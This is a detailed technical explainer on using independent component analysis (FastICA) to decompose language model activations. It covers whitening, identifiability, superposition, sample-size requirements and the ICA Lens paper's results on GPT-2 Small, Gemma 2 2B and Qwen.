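# Applying independent component analysis to language model activations: the obstacles and the workarounds

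## What independent component analysis does and what a layer of activations gives it

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for recovering hidden signals from recordings that mix them together. In the textbook example, the cocktail-party problem, two people talk at the same time in a room, and two microphones in different places record them. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices, with unknown weights that depend on the speakers' distances from the microphone. ICA can recover both voices from the recordings alone because the voices are statistically independent (the value of one at a given instant carries no information about the value of the other) and their values do not follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

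Signal-processing researchers introduced independent component analysis (ICA) in the 1980s. Neuroscientists later used it to separate eye blinks, heartbeats and muscle noise from magnetic recordings of the brain. Its use on language models is more recent. A language model computes long vectors of numbers as it processes text. Interpretability researchers, who study how such models work internally, want to break those vectors into parts that a person can understand. ICA takes little compute to try, but it has often failed on this kind of data, partly because of the data and partly because of the standard software.

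### The mixing model

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, write the model in one line:

x = As

Here x is a vector of d measured values, s is a vector of d hidden variables called the sources, and A is a d × d table of weights called the mixing matrix. Column i of A is the direction in which source i moves the measurements, so x is the sum of the columns, each multiplied by its source. The model has no noise term, and only x is observable.

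Since A and s are both unknown, ICA cannot recover the order, sign or scale of the sources. Doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged, so by convention every source has variance 1. Reversing the sign of both also leaves x unchanged, as does reordering the sources along with their columns. If ICA is fitted twice to the same data, component 17 of one fit may be component 402 of the other, with the opposite sign.

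### Centring and whitening

Before any search for sources, ICA software centres the data by subtracting the mean vector μ from every x. It then whitens them. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates after which every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. The recipe starts from the covariance matrix Σ. Its eigenvectors are the principal axes of the cloud of data points, and its eigenvalues are the variances along those axes. With the eigenvectors as the columns of U and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ,

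K = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ and z = K(x − μ).

Multiplying by Uᵀ turns the cloud so that its principal axes lie along the coordinate axes, and Λ^(−1/2) divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. A long thin cloud comes out equally wide in all directions. (Hyvärinen and Oja multiply by U once more, which turns the cloud back again; this makes no difference to what ICA can find.)

In the whitened coordinates, the mixing matrix is KA. Both z and s have the identity matrix as their covariance, so (KA)(KA)ᵀ = I, which means KA is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Whitening therefore reduces the d² unknown weights to d(d − 1)/2 unknown angles, which Hyvärinen and Oja describe as solving half of the problem. That leaves one angle in the plane, but 294,528 angles for d = 768, the width of a small language model.

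The other half of the problem is finding the right rotation, which requires more than the variances and correlations that principal component analysis uses. Any rotation of whitened data is still white, so those statistics are the same for every rotation.

### Why non-Gaussianity picks the rotation

Two independent sources, each uniform between −√3 and √3 and so with variance 1, fill a square in a scatter plot. Hyvärinen and Oja's example mixes them as x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂, which turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges run along the columns of the mixing matrix A. Whitening turns the parallelogram into a tilted square, so ICA only has to find the angle of the tilt. If the sources were Gaussian, the whitened plot would be a round cloud that looks the same from every side, and there would be no angle to find. ICA therefore cannot separate Gaussian sources from each other,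 although it can handle one Gaussian source among non-Gaussian ones.

When the sources are instead usually zero and occasionally large, nearly all the points sit at the origin and the rest lie along two lines, so the whitened plot shows a tilted cross. This case matters more for language models, because most properties a text can have are absent from most of it.

Looking for edges or arms works only when their shape is known in advance. The general criterion comes from the central limit theorem, according to which sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian. A direction that mixes two sources usually gives values closer to a bell curve than either source alone, so the directions with the least Gaussian values are the sources themselves. One way to measure this is excess kurtosis. Project the data onto a direction, call the projected values y and their mean ȳ, and compute

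κ = mean[(y − ȳ)⁴] / (mean[(y − ȳ)²])² − 3.

Excess kurtosis, κ, is 0 for a Gaussian, negative for a flat distribution and positive for one with heavy tails. A uniform source has κ = −1.2. A source that is zero 99% of the time and otherwise +10 or −10 with equal probability has κ = 97.

For a projection at angle θ between two independent sources of variance 1, the excess kurtosis κ is cos⁴θ · κ₁ + sin⁴θ · κ₂, where κ₁ and κ₂ are the excess kurtoses of the sources. At 45 degrees, the formula gives −0.6 for the two uniform sources and 48.5 for the two sparse ones, half of what each source has on its own. |κ| peaks exactly where the projection aligns with a source, so in principle one could run ICA by searching for those peaks.

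Kurtosis has a practical weakness, which is that fourth powers give a few extreme values enormous weight. One value 100 standard deviations from the mean, in a sample of a million, adds about 100 to κ by itself, more than the sparse source in the example has in total. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore recommend a measure that grows more slowly:

J(y) ∝ (E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])², with G(u) = log cosh u.

E is the average over the data, and ν is a standard Gaussian variable. Near zero, log cosh u is close to u²/2, but far from zero it grows only like |u|, so the same outlier shifts the average of G by about 0.0001. The average of G is roughly 0.375 for a Gaussian, 0.401 for the uniform source and 0.093 for the sparse one (also calculated). Because a source's average can be above or below the Gaussian value, the measure squares the difference.

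### FastICA

FastICA is the standard algorithm for finding the directions that make J large. Its one-unit version finds a single direction. It starts from a random vector w of length 1 and repeats the update

w⁺ = E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w, followed by w ← w⁺ / ‖w⁺‖,

where g is the derivative of G, which for log-cosh is tanh, and g′ = 1 − tanh². So each round takes the current scores wᵀz of all data points, squashes them with tanh, averages the points with the squashed scores as weights, subtracts a multiple of the old w and rescales to length 1. The update approximates Newton's method for finding a stationary point of E[G(wᵀz)], and there is no step size to tune. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, describe E[z g(wᵀz)] as a gradient term and the subtracted part as a regularisation that gives the algorithm its speed. According to Hyvärinen and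 Oja convergence is at least quadratic, meaning that the error in each round is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it. Their guarantee assumes that the data really follow x = As.

On perfectly Gaussian data, E[z g(wᵀz)] equals E[g′(wᵀz)] w, so the update gives w⁺ = 0. In a finite sample, w⁺ is instead a small vector of sampling noise, which the rescaling step stretches to length 1. For this reason, a direction among nearly Gaussian ones can keep changing from one iteration to the next even when the code is correct.

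To find m directions at once, the symmetric or parallel version stacks them as the rows of a matrix W and updates every row. Left alone, several rows could converge on the same direction, so after each round the algorithm makes the rows perpendicular again:

W ← (WWᵀ)^(−1/2) W.

Deflation instead extracts the components one at a time, keeping each new one perpendicular to those already found. The symmetric version gives no row priority over the others, but it couples them, so a row that fails to converge slightly disturbs the rest in every iteration.

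The algorithm stops when the rows stop moving, and a quantity called LIM tracks this. For row j,

LIM_j = | |w_j(new) · w_j(old)| − 1 |.

Both vectors have length 1, so LIM is 0 when they lie on the same line. Because of the inner absolute value, a sign flip doesn't count as movement. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, computes LIM for every row in *_fastica.py* and takes the largest value. By default, it stops once that value falls below 0.0001, a turn of about 0.8 degrees between rounds, and prints a warning if this hasn't happened after 200 rounds. LIM measures only movement, and a row can stop moving at a direction that doesn't match any source.

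### What a layer supplies

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Its value at one position in one layer is an activation. The width of the vector, d, corresponds to the number of microphones. GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, has d = 768, and Google's Gemma 2 2B has d = 2,304. Every token yields one activation per layer, so data are easy to collect. Running a million tokens through Gemma 2 2B gives a table of 2.3 billion numbers for each layer. ICA treats each row of that table as a point and ignores the order of the tokens.

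Microphones in a room record sums of voices, but it is not certain that a language model's activations are sums of sources. The case for x = As rests on the idea of a feature, a property of the text that the model is thought to represent along a direction in activation space. For instance, a feature might be that the current token is the word "after", or that the passage is about video games. If activations are sums of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present, and if the properties occur more or less independently, then the features are the sources and the directions are the columns of A. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that when these assumptions fail, FastICA still returns a set of unusually non-Gaussian projections, which may be interesting but can no longer be interpreted as hidden causes.

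Superposition is the most discussed way the assumptions could fail. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not perpendicular to one another. The simplest case is three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each partly overlaps with the other two, but this does little harm if only one feature is present at a time, because the point then lies on one of the three lines, which identifies the feature. Language has far more than 768 distinguishable properties and few of them hold at any one token, so a model would benefit from representing them this way. ICA in the form x = As, with a square A, can represent only as many features as there are dimensions.

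Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the dominant response to superposition. An SAE is a small neural network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of entry strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions, weighted by those strengths, to approximate the original. The dictionary can be much larger than d; one public SAE for Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 entries. SAEs can take a lot of resources to train. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that Gemma Scope, a public collection of hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2 models, required 4 to 16 billion training tokens per SAE, about 20 pebibytes of saved activations, and over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

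### The set-up of ICA Lens

A June 2026 paper by Sida Liu, an independent researcher, and Feijiang Han of the University of Maryland is the most thorough attempt so far to make ICA work on language models. Liu and Han had noticed that the decoder directions of public SAEs are much less Gaussian than random directions, although SAE training doesn't target that property. Searching directly for non-Gaussian directions might therefore recover part of what an SAE learns, with far less effort than training one.

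They fit ICA separately to each layer of three models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collect one million residual-stream activations from Pile-10k, a public sample of a large text collection. They cut documents off at 1,024 tokens, run the model on them, and draw token positions at random, so each activation reflects the text to its left. They also fit ICA to the embedding matrix, the fixed table of vectors the model starts with. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows, one for each token in its vocabulary.

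Liu and Han claim that ICA has been underestimated for language models. They argue that earlier studies used off-the-shelf implementations of FastICA, which are slow on activations, fail to converge on many layers and may return few or no usable components. Their example is the ICA baseline of Huben and colleagues, which ran unoptimised scikit-learn code on a CPU. They add that nobody had systematically tested ICA directions with human annotators or on downstream tasks. Counting the layers on which each implementation converges can support the complaint about software, but it can't show whether better software would have reversed the earlier verdicts on ICA, because a fit can converge on meaningless directions.

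Liu and Han write the objective as maximizing the summed log-cosh of the scores, which can mislead. Taken literally, this would favour flat distributions, because heavy tails push the average log-cosh below its Gaussian value. In practice, FastICA settles at either maxima or minima, and the components Liu and Han report are overwhelmingly heavy-tailed.

Their terms for the output are useful. The reading map

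R = WK

combines whitening and rotation in one matrix of m rows and d columns. Multiplied by a centred activation, it gives m signed component scores. The writing map D is the pseudoinverse of R and goes the other way, from scores back to activations. When m = d it is the ordinary inverse and the round trip is exact. With fewer components, whatever lies outside their span is lost. Row j of R and column j of D belong to the same component, yet they generally point in different directions. The two-microphone example shows why. Source s₁ adds equally to both recordings, so its writing direction is (2, 2), but to isolate it one has to cancel the other source, and s₁ = (3x₂ − x₁)/4 gives the reading direction (−¼, ¾). Someone who wants to know where a component is active needs R. For changing an activation along a component, or for comparing it with an SAE's decoder directions, the right matrix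 is D.

One component from the earliest layer of GPT-2 Small, for example, has a score of −22.4 at the word "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework". When Liu and Han replace "after" with "when", the score at that position is −1.0. The minus sign has no meaning in itself, because ICA doesn't determine the signs of components. The component's excess kurtosis over the million activations is 298, which indicates that its score is near zero at almost every token and very large in magnitude at a few.

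### The obstacles in order

Most layers have components that are harder to recover than this. Someone fitting ICA to a layer runs into the following difficulties, roughly in this order.

1. The features may depend on one another, or outnumber the dimensions. The theorem that makes ICA's answer unique assumes independent sources, at most one of them Gaussian, and without those conditions the returned directions need not be features.

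2. A million activations may be too few. Ricci and colleagues prove that on a simple synthetic model FastICA needs a number of samples of the order of d⁴ to find even one non-Gaussian direction from a random start.

3. A small number of activations are far longer than the rest, and they distort the mean, the covariance matrix and everything that whitening builds on them.

4. FastICA reaches its iteration limit with most rows at rest and a few still moving. The usual stopping rule looks only at the worst row, so it rejects the whole layer.

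5. A second run, from another random start or on another sample of text, may converge on different components.

6. Some layers never converge at the full width. Someone then has to settle on a smaller m, and the choice affects which components come out.

7. Stable, non-Gaussian components can still be meaningless to a reader, or useless for predicting and changing what the model does.

8. Even a flawless fit ends at d components. Asked for more, scikit-learn lowers the number to the width of the data (or to the number of samples, if that is smaller) and prints a warning.

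## Knowing which directions ICA can identify in a layer

ICA can only find identifiable directions, which are those that the distribution of the data determines up to order, sign and scale. More data or better software improves the estimate of an identifiable direction, but doesn't help find one that isn't identifiable.

### The identifiability theorem

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, proved the standard result. Suppose x = As, where the sources s are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Suppose also that the columns of A are linearly independent, which requires that there be no more sources than dimensions. Then any linear map that turns x into independent scores recovers the sources, apart from their order, sign and scale.

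The proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Under this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. Pavan and Miranda (2018) remark in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* that work on ICA relies on this theorem but rarely discusses its derivation.

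In ICA, each score is a weighted sum of the sources. By the theorem, any source that contributes to two independent scores must be Gaussian, so a non-Gaussian source can contribute to only one. If only one source is Gaussian, it cannot contribute to two scores either, because two scores that shared only that source would be correlated. Every source therefore contributes to exactly one score, and when there are as many scores as sources, each score is a single source.

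*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* gives a simpler proof based on second derivatives, which also shows where the information about direction comes from. The joint density of independent variables is a product, so its logarithm is a sum of functions of one variable each, and the matrix of second derivatives of that sum is diagonal everywhere. In whitened coordinates, with wᵢ as the reading direction of source i and pᵢ as its density, the matrix at a point z is

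H(z) = Σᵢ (log pᵢ)″(wᵢᵀz) · wᵢwᵢᵀ.

The directions wᵢ are perpendicular, so they are eigenvectors of H at every point, with the curvatures (log pᵢ)″ as eigenvalues. The log density of a Gaussian with variance 1 has curvature −1 everywhere. Two Gaussian sources therefore have equal eigenvalues at every point, and any two perpendicular directions in their plane are also eigenvectors, so ICA cannot identify the original pair. The curvature of a non-Gaussian source varies from point to point, which lets ICA identify its direction.

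Comon defined ICA more broadly than the theorem requires, as the search for a linear transformation that minimises the dependence between components. Such a transformation exists even for data without independent sources. After whitening, finding it is the same as searching for non-Gaussian directions. Mutual information, the usual measure of total dependence, equals the sum of the entropies of the individual scores minus their joint entropy. A rotation doesn't change the joint entropy, so minimising dependence means minimising the sum of the individual entropies. This favours non-Gaussian scores, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance. FastICA's log-cosh measure approximates this objective.

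### How mixing dilutes kurtosis

Kurtosis is easier to calculate with than log-cosh, and it shows how far from Gaussian a feature might be. Take a source that is active on a share p of tokens and zero elsewhere, and let its size when active follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². Then E[s²] = pσ² and E[s⁴] = 3pσ⁴, so

κ = 3pσ⁴ / (pσ²)² − 3 = 3/p − 3.

The more rarely a source is active, the less Gaussian it is. A source active on 1% of tokens has κ = 297, one active on 10% has κ = 27, and one that is always active has κ = 0 because it is Gaussian.

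Mixing removes this advantage quickly. For independent sources of variance 1, and weights whose squares add up to 1, the excess kurtosis of the weighted sum is Σ wᵢ⁴κᵢ. In an equal mixture of k sources, every squared weight is 1/k, so the mixture has 1/k of the kurtosis of one source. With k = 768 and κ = 297 for every source, that leaves 0.39, the lowest value any weighting can give. A random direction in 768 dimensions weights the sources unequally, and its excess kurtosis averages about 1.2 (from 3κ/(d + 2)). A layer could therefore consist entirely of strongly non-Gaussian sources and still look almost Gaussian in nearly every direction.

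Liu and Han projected each layer's row-normalised activations onto 32,768 random directions, onto the decoder directions of public SAEs, and onto their ICA directions. In all three models, the random projections were close to Gaussian and the ICA projections had the highest kurtosis, with the SAE projections in between. This rules out the possibility that a layer's activations form a single Gaussian cloud. It is weaker evidence for the ICA model x = As, because random projections of many kinds of high-dimensional data look Gaussian, and ICA selects directions whose projections are non-Gaussian.

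### More features than dimensions

Under superposition the features outnumber the dimensions, and dilution then affects even the right directions. Suppose that a layer has 7,680 features in 768 dimensions, all with variance 1 and κ = 297, along directions drawn independently at random. The projection onto one feature's own direction contains that feature in full and a little of every other. The squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/768, so the 7,679 other features together add a variance of about 10. The feature itself supplies one eleventh of the total, and its contribution to the kurtosis shrinks by the square of that share:

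297 / 11² ≈ 2.5.

Tilting the reading direction to cancel as much of the other features as possible raises κ only to about 3. A random direction in the same layer would have a κ of about 0.1, so the feature still stands out, but far less than a feature with κ = 297 would.

There are also ten times as many peaks as rows. FastICA keeps its rows perpendicular in whitened coordinates, but 768 random directions are not perpendicular to one another. The closest perpendicular set is about 32 degrees away from them on average (also calculated). Even with unlimited data, each component would be a blend in which one feature is prominent. Methods that fit more components than dimensions avoid this constraint but have their own difficulties.

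Assuming equal variances is too pessimistic for some features. A feature with ten times the variance of the others would supply half the variance along its own direction, which gives κ ≈ 74. ICA should therefore find strong features more easily than weak ones. The component for the word "after" in GPT-2 Small has an excess kurtosis of 298 and looks like a strong feature. If "after" made up one token in a thousand and always produced the same score, an undiluted component would have κ of about 1,000. At 298, the word would supply a little over half of the component's variance, far more than the one eleventh expected under equal variances. The word's frequency is an assumption, and single words in the earliest layer are probably the easiest case.

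### The near-Gaussian remainder

Activations may be Gaussian along some directions in a layer. Rotating a whitened Gaussian distribution doesn't change it, so ICA can't determine the k(k − 1)/2 rotation angles in a subspace of k such directions. For k = 100, that is 4,950 angles.

This problem does not affect the rest of the layer. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, each non-Gaussian source enters only one score. After whitening, the weights that turn sources into scores form a matrix whose rows and columns all have length 1. Each non-Gaussian source's column has a single non-zero entry, which must therefore be ±1, so all other entries in that row are zero. With enough data, ICA therefore recovers every non-Gaussian source exactly, and the remaining scores are an arbitrary rotation of the Gaussian part.

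ICA's output does not distinguish components that correspond to sources from arbitrary ones. Musil and Mareček (2022) point out in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* that if the user requests more components than the data have sources, some components consist only of noise.

In real activations, the boundary between directions ICA can and cannot identify is gradual. For n = 1,000,000 independent Gaussian values, the standard error of the excess kurtosis is √(24/n), about 0.005, so a component with κ = 0.5 is almost certainly not Gaussian. But a random mixture of 768 sparse sources would have a higher κ than that in the calculation above, so a κ of 0.5 is not evidence that the component is a source.

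Liu and Han's audit suggests that such components are the hard ones to interpret. They drew 150 components at random from their three models and tried to give each a label. Sorting the results by excess kurtosis gives these counts:

| Excess kurtosis | High-confidence label | Medium | Low | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or less | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Above 1.2 | 126 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Only ten components in the sample have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, and they include six of the eight that nobody could label. One of the six has a value of −1.1, close to that of a uniform distribution, so a clearly non-Gaussian component can still be unreadable. The other two unlabelled components, in the lower row of the table, have values of 11 and 75, so high kurtosis does not guarantee a readable component.

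The counts may overstate the link, because the annotation tool showed each component's kurtosis to the person choosing its label. They may also understate how much of a layer is close to Gaussian, because Liu and Han sampled only components that had converged, and directions that differ little from their neighbours are the least likely to converge.

### Features that occur together

Independence is the condition that language breaks most obviously. A legal citation nearly always occurs in legal text, and words for food tend to appear near words for drink. In layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, Liu and Han labelled one component "Financial" and another with currency names, and both are among the five strongest components at the word "bank" in "Maya stopped at the bank".

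ICA cannot exactly recover two correlated features, because whitening followed by a rotation always produces exactly uncorrelated scores. Suppose that a "legal text" feature is on at 10% of tokens, that a "legal citation" feature is on at 1%, always within legal text, and that each has a constant strength when it is on. Their correlation is 0.30, and their true reading directions are about 72 degrees apart in whitened coordinates, whereas ICA's directions must be 90 degrees apart. Even if only one component's direction is off, by the full 18 degrees, its score still correlates at 0.95 with the feature. A single overlap of this kind therefore causes little error, but the direction for a feature that overlaps with many others could be much further off.

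Two scores can also be uncorrelated and yet dependent, if they tend to be large at the same tokens with unrelated signs. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured this with the quantity

h = E[Sᵢ²Sⱼ²],

where Sᵢ and Sⱼ are two component scores with mean 0 and variance 1. Independent components have h = 1. For components that are either off or on, with a fixed size and a random sign, h is the number of times more often the two are on together than chance would predict.

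Oyama and colleagues applied scikit-learn's FastICA to 300-dimensional embeddings of 253,854 words. These embeddings are an older kind of representation that gives each word one vector regardless of context. The value of h is 1.93 for a food component, whose top words are "dishes", "sauce" and "fried", and a component for "beer" and "ale". It is 2.32 for a component about DNA and another about acids, and words that belong to both topics, such as "ribose" and "deoxyribose", contribute most of the excess. For the food component and one for statesmen and astronomers, h is 0.99. The high values come from the most dependent of 44,850 possible pairs, so a typical pair may be much less dependent.

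To test whether h tracks meaning, Oyama and colleagues took the 100 most skewed components. For each one, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, whether the component with the highest h or a random one from the 30% with the lowest h was closer in meaning. The model chose the high-h component in 69% of comparisons and the low-h one in 27%. When the fifth-highest component replaced the highest, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. The dependence that remains after ICA therefore partly reflects which topics go together.

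Dependence of this size need not move the directions that ICA finds. For two uncorrelated sources with unrelated signs, the formula for the kurtosis of a projection at angle θ gains one term:

κ(θ) = cos⁴θ · κ₁ + sin⁴θ · κ₂ + 6 sin²θ cos²θ · (h − 1).

Source 1 remains at a peak of this curve as long as κ₁ > 3(h − 1). With h = 2, this requires only κ₁ > 3, which 92% of the components in Liu and Han's audit meet. The condition is harder to meet for nested features. If the legal features had Gaussian sizes with random signs, h would be 10, and "legal text" would need an excess kurtosis above 27. A source that is active on 10% of tokens has exactly 27, so its direction is no longer a peak, and tilting it towards "legal citation" raises the kurtosis. FastICA may still return the "legal text" direction, but only because another row already points in the citation direction and the rows must stay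 perpendicular.

Oyama and colleagues studied only one type of word embedding and counted every word once, whereas a common word fills many rows in a table of activations. Anyone who has fitted ICA to a layer can compute h for all pairs of components by squaring the scores and multiplying the resulting table by its own transpose. A few extreme tokens can distort the result, since one token in a million with a score of 100 on both components adds 100 to h.

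### Independence or sparsity

Neuroscientists have argued over whether independence matters to ICA in practice. They use ICA to split functional MRI recordings, which track blood flow in small cubes of the brain called voxels, into maps of regions that are active together. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) claimed in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that FastICA and InfoMax, another common ICA algorithm, succeed on these data because the maps are sparse.

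Daubechies and colleagues drew their main evidence from artificial images of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a rectangle of raised values on a lower background. The algorithms had to recover two such images from two weighted sums of them. If the rectangles cover 15% and 20% of the image area, the images are independent when the overlap covers 3%. In one version of the test, both algorithms failed on this independent pair. Moving the rectangles apart made the images dependent, and both algorithms then succeeded. With small rectangles, covering 4% and 5%, both succeeded at every overlap tested.

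They also showed three people two flashing wedges and varied how much the wedges overlapped. Independence made little or no difference to how well ICA recovered the two brain maps. Recovery improved in most cases when they analyzed the whole brain instead of only the visual areas, which made the active region a smaller share of the data.

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the failures had a more ordinary cause. A source in ICA is the whole image, background included, and its distribution is a mixture of the two parts. For the medium and large rectangles this mixture has two humps and an excess kurtosis near zero, which is a bad case for algorithms that look for heavy tails. They repeated the test with sources that were independent by construction, and scored each separation from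 0 (perfect) to 1, counting anything below 0.1 as good:

| Size of rectangle | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 |

FastICA did best with the very large rectangles, where most of the image is active and the sources are the least sparse of the four cases. A more flexible algorithm that does not assume heavy tails separated all four well.

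Calhoun and colleagues are more convincing about the artificial images, since the near-Gaussian cases are the ones that should be difficult in theory. Their counter-example is weaker than it looks, because a source that is nearly always high and occasionally low is also sparse when measured from its usual value instead of from the background. They themselves note that sparsity depends on the choice of origin. They also used only independent sources in their new tests, so the results don't show what happens as dependence grows, and they did not repeat the experiment with the wedges. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* still gives the older description of ICA as a method that maximises independence and works well when the independence assumptions hold.

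The conclusions someone can draw from a component of a language model's activations depend on whether it is an independent source or only a direction along which a few tokens have extreme scores. An independent source's score can be interpreted without reference to the other components, and changing that score alone produces an activation that could plausibly occur in ordinary text. In the second case, the component's top examples still show what those tokens have in common. But the same tokens may also have extreme scores on related components, and changing one score without the others may give a combination that the model never produces by itself.

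The condition κ₁ > 3(h − 1) helps explain why the two readings are hard to tell apart. If features are sparse enough, ICA can find their directions even when they are moderately dependent, so a recognisable component is not evidence of independence. Measuring h between the component and the others is a more direct test. For instance, if a "Financial" component has a high h with "Department" and "Investment", it is better to interpret the three together than to treat "Financial" as a separate cause.

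## Collecting enough activations

Identifiability describes what ICA could find with unlimited data. A real fit estimates each expectation by averaging over n activations, which introduces sampling error. In a wide model, FastICA starts out almost perpendicular to every source, where the pull towards any of them may be weaker than this error. A wide model also has so many directions that some look non-Gaussian in the sample by chance.

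### Starting almost perpendicular to everything

The overlap α between two directions is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. A random direction in d dimensions typically has an overlap of about 1/√d with any fixed direction, which is 0.036 for GPT-2 Small (d = 768) and 0.021 for Gemma 2 2B (d = 2304). If a layer had 768 perpendicular sources, the closest one would have an overlap of only about 0.12 with a random starting direction.

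Restarting doesn't solve this. Auddy and Yuan (2023) show in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* that the number of random starts needed for a sizeable overlap grows exponentially with d. At d = 768, getting an overlap of 0.5 with any one of the 768 sources would take something like 10⁴⁶ starts.

A short calculation shows why a small overlap is costly. Suppose that whitened data are Gaussian in every direction except one, v, which has excess kurtosis κ. If FastICA uses kurtosis as its measure, then with unlimited data its update is

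E[z(wᵀz)³] − 3w = κ(wᵀv)³ v.

The right-hand side points along v however small the overlap is, so a single round finds the source. Without the subtracted term 3w, the old direction w would outweigh the small contribution from v. Ricci and colleagues prove both points for the standard contrast functions (the choices of G in FastICA) in the limit of large d.

With n activations, each of the d coordinates of the average has a standard error of about √(15/n), so the error vector has a length of about √(15d/n). The useful part has length |κ|α³, which is |κ|/d^(3/2) at a random start. For the useful part to be the longer of the two,

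n > 15d⁴/κ².

With less data than this, a round can still increase the overlap if n is above 15d³/κ². Replacing kurtosis with log-cosh raises both figures about sevenfold but leaves the powers of d unchanged. These estimates are rough because they treat everything except one source as Gaussian.

### Orders of d, d² and d⁴

Ricci and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a theorem. In their main example, every data point is

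x = S(√β ν v + z),

where z is Gaussian noise, ν is +1 or −1 with equal probability, β sets the strength of the signal, and S is the whitening matrix.

They prove that with fewer than about d³ samples, one round of FastICA leaves the overlap at its starting level of about 1/√d. When the number of samples n is between d³ and d⁴, the overlap after one round is at most on the order of √(n/d⁴). With on the order of d⁴ samples, one round recovers v almost perfectly. The theorem covers only the first round, so it doesn't rule out slow progress over many rounds.

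Their simulations cover later rounds, with d = 50 and β = 15. With d² = 2,500 samples per round, the overlap stayed near its starting value of 0.14. With about 273,000 samples, it rose slowly and varied a lot between runs. With d⁴ = 6.25 million, FastICA found v within a few rounds. These runs used fresh samples in each round, but reusing the same samples gave similar results.

Other methods could need far fewer samples. Auddy and Yuan prove that order d samples are enough in principle, and that the best achievable error (the sine of the angle to the true direction) is then of order √(d/n) for n samples. For a million activations, this is 0.028 at d = 768 and 0.048 at d = 2,304, so precision is a minor concern once the search has succeeded. However, their estimator needs kurtosis estimates for up to 9^d directions, which is impossible at these widths. They also show that a large class of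 efficient algorithms, those whose output is a low-degree polynomial of the data, fails below order d² samples, apart from logarithmic factors. This does not rule out an efficient algorithm that needs between d² samples and the d⁴ that FastICA needs from a random start.

### Why activations may need fewer

The d⁴ requirement may not carry over to language models, because the source in Ricci and colleagues' example is weak by the standards of text. With β = 15, its excess kurtosis is −1.76 (calculated from their model), compared with 298 for the "after" component in GPT-2 Small. If the requirement did carry over, ICA would be infeasible, since it would need 350 billion activations for GPT-2 Small and 28 trillion for Gemma 2 2B.

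The estimate above depends on the square of κ, so this difference has a large effect. For κ = 297 and d = 768, progress from a random start requires about 77,000 activations with kurtosis and about 550,000 with log-cosh, so a million would be enough for such a source. Features that superposition has diluted to κ = 2.5 would need over a billion activations even with kurtosis, so sample size limits ICA mainly to strong features.

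The theorem also assumes that the distribution along v isn't too heavy-tailed compared with a Gaussian. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens, and has a Gaussian-distributed size when active, violates this assumption. It isn't clear how much the violation helps. Ricci and colleagues ran simulations with a Laplace distribution, which has moderately heavy tails, and found the same dependence on d, though the results varied more between runs.

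A third difference is that a layer may contain hundreds of non-Gaussian directions, and FastICA only has to move towards one of them. The closest of 768 sources has about 3.3 times the typical overlap with the starting direction. The pull towards a source grows with the cube of the overlap, so the pull towards the closest one is about 36 times stronger, which lowers the number of activations needed by a factor of more than a thousand. This helps FastICA find one source, but a full-width fit has to find all of them, including the weak ones.

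Results on real images support the more optimistic view. Ricci and colleagues ran FastICA on patches of ImageNet photographs and tracked the contrast function on test data. With n = 2d patches, it stayed close to its starting value. With n = 2d², it changed clearly from the start, which is earlier than their theory predicts. They attribute this to the strong non-Gaussianity of images. To check, they compared the fourth moment along edge-detecting filters with that along random directions. The ratio was higher than 2, the value for a Laplace source, although their estimates converged slowly as the patches grew. The experiment shows that FastICA found some non-Gaussian structure at n = 2d², which is a weaker result than recovering a full set of components.

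Liu and Han's audit suggests the same for text. They fitted ICA to only 0.19d² activations from Gemma 2 2B, yet most of the components they audited received a confident label.

### Algorithms that need only d² samples

One way to shorten the search is to change the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way of training neural networks, moves w a small step after each sample. Ricci and colleagues show that on their model it needs about d³ samples, already fewer than FastICA. They then smooth the contrast function by replacing its value at w with an average over the directions

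(w + λu)/‖w + λu‖,

where u is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. The best λ is about d^(1/4), or 5.3 for d = 768, so the average runs over directions about 79 degrees away from w. These faraway directions carry information that is missing close to w, where the contrast function is nearly flat.

Smoothing reduces the number of samples needed to about d², but only if the contrast function suits the data. Kurtosis works on Ricci and colleagues' model, whereas log-cosh still needs d³ samples. They tested smoothed SGD only on synthetic data, with d = 40. Relying on kurtosis is awkward for activations, because it is the measure that extreme values distort most.

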